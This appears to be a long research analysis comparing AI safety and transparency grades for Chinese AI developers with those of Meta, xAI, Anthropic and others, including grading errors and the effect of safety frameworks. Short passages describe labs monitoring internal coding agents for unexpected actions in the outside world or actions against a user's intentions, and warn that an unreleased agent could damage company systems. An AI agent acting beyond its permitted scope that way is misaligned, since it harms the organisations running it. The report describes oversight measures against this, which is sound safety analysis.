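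The five companies that answered the survey in 2026 ranked in the top five. This doesn't show that answering raised their scores, because a company with more safety work to report has more reason to respond. Meta's score rose 0.22 points when it began answering, and xAI's fell 0.52 when it stopped, but DeepSeek's fell 0.55 even though it answered neither survey.

Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. If all ten counted equally, going from the equivalent of an F to an A on this indicator would add 0.4 points to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. The content of the answers can raise scores by more, as it did for Meta, whose score for whistleblowing policy more than doubled.

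### Z.ai's answers

The table shows how each of Z.ai's answers changed the evidence available to the panel. Answers marked "probably" are attributed to Z.ai based on their position in the institute's table.

| Subject | Z.ai's answer | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | No changes since the previous year | None |
| Outside testing before release | None commissioned | Lowered it |
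| Rules for internal use of models | Formal risk management, but less strict than for public release (probably) | Raised it |
| Safeguards for internal use | Misuse filters, logs, analysis of all interactions and live monitoring (probably) | Raised it |
| Version tested | The same version that it released | Raised it slightly |
| Safety team | At least ten technical staff who work on immediate product safety | Raised it, but showed no long-term research |
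| Reporting unacceptable risks | Policy to notify a regulator but not the public (probably) | Raised it |
| Safety framework | None published yet | Confirmed a gap |
| Plan for controlling AGI | An internal plan exists | Raised it |
| Emergency response | All five measures listed in the survey | Raised it |
| Readable reasoning | Supports two of the three principles listed (probably) | Raised it slightly |
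| Training a model for dangerous tasks | Tested in one area, deceptive alignment and autonomy (probably) | Raised it |

The plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) matters most for the Existential Safety domain. Z.ai was still working on a plan in December 2025, but by 2026 it claimed to have an internal one for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. It said it had not published the plan because the field is developing rapidly and many solutions remain uncertain.

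That is a weak reason for keeping the whole plan private. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks and later revised them, and Z.ai could do the same. Anthropic also told the institute that its plan was internal, but linked to a published document.

Reviewers could reasonably withhold credit for a plan that nobody outside Z.ai can read. But Z.ai's answer conflicts with the institute's criticism that the company defers "entirely" to government guidance. It would be fairer to say that Z.ai reports having a plan but gives outsiders no way to assess it.

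The answers on internal use are more specific. If the answers are Z.ai's, the company logs all staff prompts and model outputs and keeps the logs for at least 30 days. It also analyses them all for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by a model to act in the outside world. Live monitoring can automatically edit or replace suspicious outputs.

Those safeguards address the danger that an unreleased model working as a coding agent could damage a company's systems long before the public can use it. But the company did not select the option of giving staff access to helpful-only models only temporarily and only for legitimate research.

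Z.ai's survey answers are hard to verify because it mostly chose from a list of good practices that the institute had written, and it supplied no documents. OpenAI gave the panel more detail. It explained that a reasoning model reviews conversations with the company's internal coding agents and alerts staff to actions that may conflict with a user's intentions, and it linked to a description of the system.

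Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek left the question unanswered. All three received an F in Risk Assessment, so Z.ai gained no visible advantage from its candour. A company loses nothing by admitting that it commissioned no tests if reviewers treat silence as a "no", but it has good reason to skip the question if they judge an admission more harshly than silence.

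### The emergency plan printed under Alibaba's name

The published survey responses settle whose emergency system the institute describes under Alibaba Cloud's name in the Current Harms grading sheet. It is Z.ai's.

The survey lists five measures for companies to select: rapid return to an earlier model, an emergency plan with a named commander, 24-hour government contacts, a tested ability to quickly tighten safeguards or restrict functions such as web browsing, and a full live emergency drill in the past year.

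Z.ai was the only company to select all five. OpenAI and Anthropic chose "Other" and described their arrangements in their own words or linked to documents. The details in Alibaba Cloud's entry match the wording of the options Z.ai selected. Alibaba Cloud did not answer in December 2025 either, so the institute can't have carried the answers over from an earlier Alibaba response.

The institute made a similar mistake with two American companies. In the survey results, it prints Google DeepMind's explanation of late changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro under OpenAI as well, but its Risk Assessment sheet reports that OpenAI released the version of GPT-5.5 it had tested.

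The mix-up probably had little effect on the grades. The panel also received the survey results, and the institute credits Z.ai elsewhere with "meaningful incident-response infrastructure". If every reviewer gave Alibaba Cloud one grade point too many on the incident indicator and Z.ai one too few, correcting this would lower Alibaba Cloud's overall score by about 0.02 and raise Z.ai's by the same amount. Z.ai's lead would grow from 0.01 to about 0.05. This estimate assumes that all nine indicators in the domain counted equally.

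### The ten Information Sharing indicators

In July 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D in Information Sharing, and DeepSeek received a D-. Anthropic had the highest grade, a B+. The table summarises the institute's evidence on the Chinese companies and Anthropic.

| Indicator | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | None published | None published | None published | Published for its apps |
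| Specification of intended behaviour | None published | None published | None published | Published |
| G7 reporting on AI safety | No report | No report | No report | Report submitted |
| EU code of practice | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance | Signed |
| Seoul commitments | Signed, but no framework published | Not signed | Not signed | Signed, with a framework |
| Survey | Answered | No answer | No answer | Answered |
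| Call to prohibit superintelligence | Signed by the chief executive | No signatures | No signatures | Signed by six staff, but no leaders |
| Reporting serious incidents | Legal duties only | Legal duties only | Legal duties only | Reporting procedures and published misuse reports |
| Openness about extreme risks | Some discussion by leaders | Rare | Some discussion by staff | Frequent |
| Work on safety regulation | Entry left blank | Helped draft the labelling standard | Helped draft a voluntary security standard | Endorsed state safety laws |

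A system prompt is a set of instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything. If Z.ai published its chatbot's system prompt, outsiders could check whether the company tells GLM to avoid certain subjects or to handle questions about self-harm carefully. Even Anthropic's disclosure is incomplete, because its published prompts leave out the descriptions of the model's tools.

A behaviour specification is a long document that describes how a model should act, including when instructions conflict. OpenAI's has about 28,000 words and ranks the company's rules above those of developers and users. Outsiders can use such a document to tell whether a bad answer was a malfunction or something the company intended.

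Releasing a model's weights does not reveal the developer's system prompt or the behaviour the developer was aiming for. A hospital that runs GLM-5 itself can write its own system prompt, but it still doesn't know what behaviour Z.ai intended. People who use Z.ai's app don't know that either, and they also can't see the app's system prompt.

The indicators for voluntary commitments are less suited to the Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute notes that none of the three is based in a G7 country, so reviewers have good reason to ignore their missing G7 reports. The EU code is a fairer test. In December 2025, the institute advised all three to consider signing it, and the July sheet still records no public stance from any of them.

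Z.ai's best result is on the call to prohibit superintelligence. Peng Zhang of Z.ai was the only one of the nine companies' chief executives to sign it. Cumming counted more than 120,000 signatures by December 2025. Zhang's signature doesn't commit Z.ai to stopping any particular project.

Government restrictions may partly explain DeepSeek's silence. The institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to speak to the media without approval. DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli nevertheless warned about AI's effects on society and jobs at a state-backed technology conference.

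On incident reporting, the institute uses the same text for all three companies, explaining that Chinese law requires them to remove illegal content, correct their models and inform the authorities. It does not report how any of the three does this.

The institute had more information about Z.ai. The survey includes the policy on notifying a regulator, which is probably Z.ai's, and the 24-hour contacts with government agencies, which are certainly Z.ai's. The institute left both strengths out of Z.ai's entry on incident reporting, although it used OpenAI's survey answer to record a weakness in OpenAI's entry, the lack of a written requirement to notify any outside body.

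Z.ai's D also looks harsh on the institute's own grading scale. Companies get a C if they share limited information, take part selectively in outside efforts and hold mixed or neutral positions on regulation. That describes Z.ai fairly well, since it answers the survey and signed the Seoul commitments. Companies get a D if they rarely disclose anything meaningful and their messages downplay risks or discourage oversight. Z.ai's missing framework and specification fit the description of poor disclosure, but its chief executive's signature is inconsistent with downplaying risks or discouraging oversight.

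In December, Z.ai and DeepSeek both received a C- on the same ten indicators, and Alibaba Cloud received a D+. The July sheet contains almost no new evidence that would explain the decline. In the extreme risks domain, the institute recaps evidence from earlier editions for Z.ai and DeepSeek but gives recent updates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It lists DeepSeek's model there as V3.2, although the panel assessed V4 elsewhere. Reviewers may have lowered the grades because they saw no progress, or because these entries seemed sparse compared with the others.

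The sheet gives no obvious reason for ranking Alibaba Cloud above DeepSeek. Alibaba helped draft a binding standard and DeepSeek a voluntary one, but DeepSeek's staff have spoken more about severe risks. The difference between their scores may be very small, since a D can be worth 1.0 and a D- almost as much.

### How many of the sources are Chinese

The Information Sharing sheet links to six documents specifically about Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Two are in Chinese, both from the government's national standards platform. The other four are Z.ai's survey response, the technical report on GLM-5, and articles from Reuters and the South China Morning Post. The institute links to no Chinese-language statement, policy or interview from any of the companies.

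The tables on biological, chemical and cyberattack tests in the Risk Assessment sheet link to only one document about the three companies, the English-language report on GLM-5. The institute cites the Guardian and Deutsche Welle, among other sources, on Alibaba's dismissal of the employee who reported a sexual assault, although the story first spread on Alibaba's intranet and Chinese social media.

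Despite these counts, the institute did consider some Chinese evidence. It summarises Chinese laws, draft standards and policy documents in some detail, and occasionally gives the original Chinese terms. One panel member, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. The institute says it used the same search methods and standards of evidence for every company, but doesn't say which languages it searched in.

Using the same method for every company can still disadvantage some of them. An English search for a safety policy will find Anthropic's easily, because Anthropic publishes in English. It may miss a policy that Alibaba has published only on a Chinese website.

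Z.ai's blank entry on regulation shows how such a gap could arise. The institute used the standards platform to establish that DeepSeek and Alibaba had each helped draft a standard. Z.ai may have contributed to other standards, which someone who reads Chinese could check. Until someone does, the blank entry is poor evidence that Z.ai took no part in the process.

A wider search would not necessarily favour the Chinese companies. It might find staff guidelines or talks on safety, but also user complaints, court cases or official warnings. A Chinese cybersecurity centre, for example, found that Zhipu's chatbot Qingyan collected too much personal data.

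### Absent, private or overlooked information

An empty entry can mean that the information doesn't exist, that the company keeps it private, or that the institute overlooked it. The table gives an example of each from the evidence on Z.ai.

| Situation | Example | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The information does not exist | Outside tests that Z.ai commissioned before release | A low grade for the missing practice |
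| The company keeps it private | Z.ai's plan for controlling AGI | No credit for disclosure, but no claim that Z.ai has no plan |
| The institute had it but left it out | Z.ai's emergency contacts with government agencies | A correction to the entry |

Nearly all the clear examples concern Z.ai because it answered the survey. For Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, outsiders usually can't tell whether a policy is unpublished or was overlooked. Alibaba's code of ethics, for example, mentions separate whistleblower rules, which could be confidential or on a Chinese-language page that the institute missed.

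All three companies almost certainly have private security assessments, because Chinese law requires one before a public AI service launches. The panel has seen none of them, though they may contain little about the most severe dangers.

The sheets also omit some information that is public and available in English. The institute left out who owns Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Language can't explain that omission, because companies listed in Hong Kong, such as Z.ai and Alibaba Group, publish their filings in English and Chinese.

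The difference between doing no safety work and not publishing it matters less in Information Sharing than in the other domains, because a company that keeps its safety plan private has not shared it, regardless of what the plan contains. In Risk Assessment or Existential Safety, a private document could show that the company does work for which the panel gave it no credit.

Overlooked documents could plausibly change a grade, but they are unlikely to close the gap with the leaders. If new evidence raised Alibaba Cloud from a D to a C in Information Sharing, its overall score would rise by about 0.17 points, to 1.04. That would earn it an overall D, still behind Meta at 1.32. To match Google DeepMind's 2.01, Alibaba Cloud would need to gain an average of 1.14 points per domain.

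The institute could settle many of these questions fairly easily by having a Chinese-speaking researcher check every blank entry and by sending each company a draft in Chinese to correct before grading. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek could help by answering the survey. They could skip the sensitive questions, though even answering "no" would give readers more information than leaving a blank.

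## Scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

In December 2025, DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index and Alibaba scored 26, while the average for all 13 companies was 41. DeepSeek disclosed more than average about how it built its model. Both companies scored below the overall average mainly because they disclosed less about what happens after a model's release.

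The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts companies' disclosures instead of judging their conduct, so its scores are a useful check on the safety grades. However, both the scores and the grades depend on what companies make public.

### One hundred yes-or-no indicators

Each of the 100 indicators is worth one point, and a company's score is the total. The indicators fall into three domains:

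- Upstream (34 indicators) covers what goes into a model, such as training data, human labour and computing power.
- Model (30 indicators) covers the model's design, abilities, risks, safeguards and release.
- Downstream (36 indicators) covers the model's use after release, including who uses it and how the company handles misuse.

A company earns the point for an indicator only if its disclosure meets a written definition. Meta disclosed the type of chip it used to train Llama 4 and the total hours of chip time, but left out the number of chips, which the hardware indicator also requires. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion, according to Wan and colleagues.

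This leaves much less room for personal judgement than the safety panel's letter grades do. The researchers also publish a report on each company that explains every point, while the panel's individual grades are confidential.

The drawback is that all points count equally. A company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing a risk evaluation. Subjects with more indicators also carry more weight. Data acquisition has twelve indicators and risks have only five, so data acquisition counts more than twice as much.

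### Chinese companies in each edition

Stanford CRFM created the index to encourage companies to share more information. The first two editions, in October 2023 and May 2024, included no Chinese developers. The average score rose from 37 to 58 between them, then fell to 41 in 2025, partly because the criteria became stricter. Only nine indicators stayed exactly the same. The December 2025 edition is the latest on the project's website, and Wan and colleagues have since published their paper on it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

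For that edition, the researchers contacted 23 developers, including at least five from China. Zhipu did not respond, and 01.AI and Baidu declined to take part. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not submit reports either, but the researchers scored them anyway as the leading Chinese developers.

Zhipu, now Z.ai, therefore has no transparency score, and the index can't show whether it really discloses more than its Chinese competitors.

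### Scores by domain

The table compares the two Chinese companies with five others and the average. Wan and colleagues publish each company's total score and its percentages for the larger groups of indicators. The domain scores below are calculated from those figures.

| Company | Upstream (of 34) | Model (of 30) | Downstream (of 36) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (highest score) | 34 | 28 | 33 | 95 |
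| Anthropic | 3 | 17 | 26 | 46 |
| Average of 13 companies | 9.2 | 13.8 | 17.8 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 14 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta | 7 | 12 | 12 | 31 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 12 | 8 | 26 |
| Mistral | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| xAI | 1 | 5 | 8 | 14 |

DeepSeek scored almost two points above average in the upstream domain and matched the average in the model domain. In the downstream domain, it scored nearly 11 points below average, the lowest of all 13 companies. Alibaba scored below average in all three domains, by about three points in upstream, two in model and ten in downstream.

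The American companies averaged 43 and the two Chinese ones 29. Much of that gap comes from IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses and scored 95 and 72. The other seven American companies averaged 31.

### Where DeepSeek and Alibaba gained and lost points

The next table converts the published percentages into points. It leaves out four small groups of indicators, 11 in total, on which DeepSeek scored five points and Alibaba three.

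| Group (number of indicators) | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Meta | xAI | Mistral | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition (12) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 3.7 |
| Data properties (5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Computing power (9) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Model information (4) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Model access (4) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Capabilities (4) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |
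| Risks (5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Safeguards in the model (5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Release (8) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Usage data (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Impact (7) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 3.0 |
| Rules for model behaviour (4) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Acceptable use policy (5) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
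| Safeguards for later use (5) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.8 |

Both Chinese companies scored well on basic facts about their models. They described the architecture in detail and named any models they had built on, while Google, OpenAI and Amazon got no points for model information. Only five companies, including both Chinese ones, disclosed the size of their training data.

DeepSeek and Alibaba got the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators. DeepSeek alone scored on nine of the other 12, including how long the final training run took, what hardware it used, and how it divided computing power between teams. Alibaba alone scored on the remaining three, for explaining how it numbers and retires versions of its model and for offering safeguards to outside developers and business customers.

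Most AI companies disclose little about their data sources. DeepSeek and Alibaba each got two of the 12 points for data acquisition, the median score and one point more than OpenAI. Only IBM named its licensed data sources. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also lists both Chinese companies among the ten that disclosed nothing about energy, carbon emissions or water.

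Alibaba got none of the ten points for risks and safeguards in the model, and DeepSeek got two. DeepSeek listed the risks it had considered and the safeguards it had added in training, but published no adequate evaluation of either. Neither company stated what level of risk it would consider unacceptable. This fits the nearly empty entries on dangerous-capability tests in the safety index. However, only four of the 13 companies published risk evaluations when they released their models, and Google and Meta were not among them.

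DeepSeek and Alibaba failed most clearly on what happens after release. They got no points on any of the 19 indicators for usage data, impact and monitoring. These cover, for example, how many people use the model, whether the company rewards people who find flaws, and whether it reports security incidents and misuse. Companies averaged 6.2 points, and xAI was the only other company in the table to get none.

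Open weights are a poor excuse for this. A developer can't see how people use private copies of its model, but several of the usage indicators cover only the channels for which it has data. In some cases, the researchers also give points to a company that says it lacks the information and names who has it. IBM also releases its model's weights, and it got 17 of the 19 points.

### Two disagreements with the safety index

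The Future of Life Institute credits both DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud with watermarking based on China's labelling law. In the transparency index, neither company got the point for disclosing how people can detect content from its model, because the researchers require the company itself to disclose this. The researchers prepared their reports in May and June 2025, so the companies may have disclosed more since then.

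The second disagreement favours DeepSeek. The institute records that DeepSeek has published neither a system prompt nor a specification of how its model should behave. Yet DeepSeek got three of the index's four points for model behaviour, which cover permitted behaviour, the desired style of response, the system prompt and whether users can see the model's reasoning. It must therefore have earned a point for the system prompt, the style of response, or both. The index and the institute may apply different standards, and the institute assessed DeepSeek a year later, but the institute may also have missed something.

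### Do open weights and technical papers help?

Releasing a model's weights earns only one point directly. The five open-weight developers averaged 50 points and the eight closed developers 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that scored 66, account for the difference. Open weights made almost no difference to the totals of the best-known companies. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged just under 30, as did the seven closed developers other than Writer.

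DeepSeek and Alibaba outscored Anthropic on the upstream domain and the model information group combined. Most of the 38 indicators there are on technical subjects that a research paper might cover. DeepSeek got 14 of those points, Alibaba 9 and Anthropic 4. Anthropic did better on the 46 indicators for risks, safeguards and downstream use, with 33 points to DeepSeek's 9 and Alibaba's 8.

Technical openness therefore raises the Chinese companies' scores, especially DeepSeek's, but it doesn't make up for missing policies and incident reports. A hospital choosing a model, for example, could learn much about DeepSeek-R1's design but little about how DeepSeek handles reported flaws.

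Alibaba could lose some of this advantage in a later edition. The researchers scored Qwen 3, an open-weight model, but the company now keeps the weights of its flagship Max model private. Mistral scored 55 in 2024 for an open-weight model and 18 in 2025 for the closed Mistral Medium 3. It lost all 15 of its upstream points, but it had also stopped submitting its own report, which may have contributed to the drop.

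### Scoring companies that sent no report

According to Stanford CRFM, seven companies submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers wrote the reports for the other six: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The two Chinese companies were typical in not submitting their own reports. Stanford CRFM notes that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit one in 2025, down from 74% in 2024.

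For these six companies, the researchers searched official websites, code repositories, model cards, technical papers and reports to regulators. They also used an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, that could make up to ten searches for each indicator. The researchers checked what it found and made all the scoring decisions themselves.

Information about Alibaba seems to have been the hardest to find. The agent found extra information on 16 indicators, 14 of them downstream, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on another 16. For DeepSeek, the figures were 11 and 9. Since the agent and the researchers each missed this much, both could have missed some of the same documents.

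A Chinese-speaking member of the team handled non-English documents and did an extra search for both companies. That makes the companies' zeros on usage, impact and monitoring more convincing than blank entries based mainly on English sources. Wan and colleagues still acknowledge that some information may have been harder to find, and that their indicators may reflect Western ideas. Chinese companies may, for example, coordinate with their government in ways the indicators don't capture.

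Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the rest. A company can use its report to publish new information that no outside search could have found. On about 20 of the 34 upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports got a point.

Companies that prepared their own reports may also be more open in general. The researchers checked this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released weights or terms of use. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5, about three-quarters as many. Across the whole index, the others scored less than half as many points as the companies with reports. The missing reports therefore probably explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

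All 13 companies could also respond to their initial scores, and scores rose by almost ten points on average during this stage. DeepSeek took part, but there is no sign that Alibaba did. An average gain would have put Alibaba at about 36, ahead of DeepSeek and OpenAI. This estimate is rough because Alibaba may have had less to add. Meta wrote a full report and still finished one point behind DeepSeek.

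### How the two rankings compare

Seven companies appear in both the transparency index and the AI Safety Index of December 2025. The ranks below count only those seven.

| Company | Safety score | Safety rank | Transparency score | Transparency rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 46 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 35 | 3 |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the safety index) | 2.08 | 3 | 41 | 2 |
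| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 5 | 31 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 6 | 32 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 7 | 26 | 6 |

The two orders are fairly similar. Spearman's rank correlation measures this on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 16) / (7 × 48) ≈ 0.71.

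With only seven companies, unrelated rankings would match at least this well about one time in 20. More than half of the mismatch comes from xAI, and the correlation would be 0.89 without that company.

DeepSeek ranks two places higher for transparency than for safety, and Alibaba ranks one place higher. Neither difference is strong evidence that the safety panel treated the companies unfairly. DeepSeek scored only one point more than Meta on transparency, and Alibaba ranks higher there only because xAI scored so badly.

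DeepSeek's lead over Meta also comes from disclosures about computing power and training methods, although Meta got five more points on the downstream indicators. A safety reviewer has little reason to reward such disclosures, for example how long a training run took. On the ten indicators for risks and safeguards in the model, Anthropic and OpenAI got seven points each, Google three, DeepSeek two, Meta one, and Alibaba and xAI none.

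Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba comes close to disclosing its risk evaluations, safeguards and incidents as fully as Anthropic does, so missing documents could explain a gap in safety grades. If a Chinese company did disclose as much and still received a much lower grade, missing documents would not explain the difference. Reviewers might have found its safety work inadequate or judged it more harshly.

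Both indices give little credit for safety work that a company keeps private, so their similar rankings don't confirm that the safety grades measure conduct. The transparency scores are for flagship models chosen in May 2025, while the safety panel considered evidence up to November.

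## What separates the Chinese companies from Meta, xAI and Mistral

Judging by the July 2026 scores, the lack of safety frameworks explains only part of why Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have low grades. Meta, which has a framework, scored 1.32, and Z.ai, which has none, scored 0.88. The difference in their Safety Frameworks scores accounts for between a quarter and half of that gap. Meta's published tests and whistleblowing arrangements probably account for more.

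The explanation fits other companies even less well. xAI ranked below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud even though it had a framework. In December 2025, Z.ai was slightly ahead of Meta even though it had not published a framework.

### The gap with Meta by domain

One can split the gap between two companies' overall scores by subtracting their grades in each domain, adding up the differences and dividing by six. The table uses the numerical value of each letter grade, and a negative number means the first company did worse.

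| Domain | Meta minus Z.ai | Meta minus Alibaba Cloud | Meta minus DeepSeek | Anthropic minus Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Existential Safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
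| Total | 2.9 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Total divided by six | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.98 |
| Published gap | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.78 |

Meta scored a combined 3.9 points higher than Z.ai across four domains, but 1.0 point lower in Current Harms. About a quarter of the 3.9 points came from Safety Frameworks, and a third each came from Risk Assessment and Governance.

The missing framework matters more for DeepSeek, whose F in Safety Frameworks earns no points, than for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which each have a D-. As a result, this domain is the largest part of Meta's lead over DeepSeek. It accounts for only 2.0 of the 11.9 points between Z.ai and Anthropic. That is about a sixth, the same as an equal split across the six domains, while Governance accounts for a quarter.

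Meta's leads calculated from the letter values are accurate to within 0.1, but Anthropic's lead over Z.ai is overstated by 0.20. This is because rounding lowered Z.ai's six scores by about 1.9 points in total and Anthropic's by only about 0.7.

The figures for single domains are less certain than the totals. Meta's C- in Safety Frameworks could be any score from 1.7 to just under 2.0, and Z.ai's D- any score from 0.7 to just under 1.0, so the difference is between 0.7 and 1.3 points, or 0.12 to 0.22 points of the overall score. In Risk Assessment, the difference could be anything from 0.6 to 1.7 points, because an F covers a wide range.

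Safety Frameworks could therefore have mattered more than Risk Assessment. But it could have mattered more than Risk Assessment and Governance combined only if nearly every unpublished decimal was at the end of its possible range that favors this result.

### How much a framework would add

The next table estimates what each company without a framework would have scored if it had published one as good as xAI's, Meta's or Anthropic's and its other grades had stayed the same. The ranges reflect the rounding.

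| Company | July 2026 score | With xAI's D | With Meta's C- | With Anthropic's B- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.88–0.98 | 1.00–1.10 | 1.16–1.26 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.87–0.97 | 0.99–1.09 | 1.15–1.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.52–0.69 | 0.64–0.80 | 0.80–0.97 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.38–0.55 | 0.50–0.66 | 0.66–0.83 |

Every figure in the table is below Meta's 1.32. A framework like Meta's would raise Z.ai's score by 0.1 to 0.2, enough to move it from a D- to a D. DeepSeek would gain 0.2 to 0.3 and might overtake xAI, but it would stay behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud even if they published nothing. Z.ai would need a B+ in this domain to catch up with Meta through it alone, and no company has a grade above B- there.

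Conversely, if Meta had received Z.ai's D- for Safety Frameworks, its overall score would have been between 1.10 and 1.20. With an F, it would have been between 0.99 and 1.15. Meta would have stayed in fourth place either way.

A company can earn a C- with a flawed safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but considered its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. They also objected that Meta does not disclose its thresholds and gives its board no power over releases. A Chinese company could leave similar gaps and still get most of the direct benefit of publishing a framework.

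### Effects on the other domains

These estimates leave out the indirect effects of a framework. A company that takes its framework seriously has to decide which dangers to test for, which results would be alarming and who can stop a release. If it publishes the tests, it also earns credit in Risk Assessment. The institute notes that the leading companies' testing is tied to their frameworks.

The July grades seem to show this effect clearly. All five companies with a framework passed Risk Assessment, and all four without one failed.

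California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise, at release, the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks. Developers that write a framework therefore end up publishing much of what the Risk Assessment panel looks for.

SemiAnalysis found that only nine of 857 Chinese releases had a matching safety result available at or before launch, according to China Economic Review. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of them. A framework that required a published assessment before each major release would give customers and officials the results while they could still act on them.

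If Z.ai matched Meta in both Safety Frameworks and Risk Assessment, its overall score would rise to about 1.26 (between 1.10 and 1.38, allowing for rounding), roughly level with Meta's. If it also matched Meta's D+ in Governance, it would reach about 1.48 and probably move ahead, because Z.ai has the better grade in Current Harms.

A framework would do little to improve a company's governance score, however, because most of the governance indicators concern whistleblowing, which requires a separate policy.

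Careful testing may also partly explain why some companies have frameworks, since a company that already tests its models carefully will find it easier to write one. The clear split in July between companies with and without frameworks was also new. In December 2025, the panel gave Z.ai a passing grade of D+ in Risk Assessment even though it had no framework, while Meta and xAI, which had frameworks, each received a D.

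### xAI's framework without a better rank

xAI scored 0.65 in July, 0.23 less than Z.ai and 0.22 less than Alibaba Cloud. Its framework earned it a D, one step above their D-, and it also did better than them in Risk Assessment. But it received an F in Current Harms, where both Chinese companies had a C-. That difference alone lowered xAI's overall score by 0.17 to 0.33 relative to theirs, so it can explain the whole gap.

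Leaving out Current Harms, xAI may have scored slightly higher than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but the published scores don't show a clear advantage. In the other five domains, xAI averaged between 0.64 and 0.78, Z.ai between 0.66 and 0.72, and Alibaba Cloud between 0.64 and 0.70. A clear lead could have meant that xAI's framework helped where frameworks matter, which would make xAI a poor counterexample.

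xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 follows the three headings of the company's framework: potential for abuse, worrying tendencies, and abilities that can serve both good and harmful purposes. But the institute found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision, so someone who reads both documents still can't tell what test result would have made xAI hold the model back. Meta's report on Muse Spark, by contrast, shows how the model's risk rating led to the decision to release it with safeguards.

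The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Despite its framework, xAI thus placed just one step above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had teams but no framework. That seems about right, since neither arrangement gives outsiders much reason to expect a company to stop a dangerous release.

xAI's worst failure had little to do with frameworks for catastrophic risks. In early 2026, users of X had Grok produce sexualised images of real people. The institute cites an estimate of about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, of which around 23,000 depicted children. xAI first blamed users and then restricted image editing by Grok's account on X, but reporters found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app. A better policy on biological weapons would not have prevented any of this.

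### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

In December 2025, xAI, Z.ai and Meta finished fourth, fifth and sixth, with scores of 1.17, 1.12 and 1.10. Slightly different grades from a few reviewers could have changed their order. Axios reported that by July, Meta had climbed to fourth and xAI had dropped to seventh.

The table shows the grades behind those changes, together with Mistral's first set of grades.

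| Domain | Meta, December | Meta, July | xAI, December | xAI, July | Mistral, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D+ | D | D- | F |
| Current Harms | D+ | D- | F | F | F |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | C- | D+ | D | F |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | D | D+ | D | F | F |
| Information Sharing | D- | D+ | C | D | D- |
| Overall score | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

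Meta improved in four domains, most of all in Information Sharing. Its first survey response probably helped. Reviewers also noticed a change in the company's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle, but they still described its disclosure record as weak and its stance on safety regulation as adversarial.

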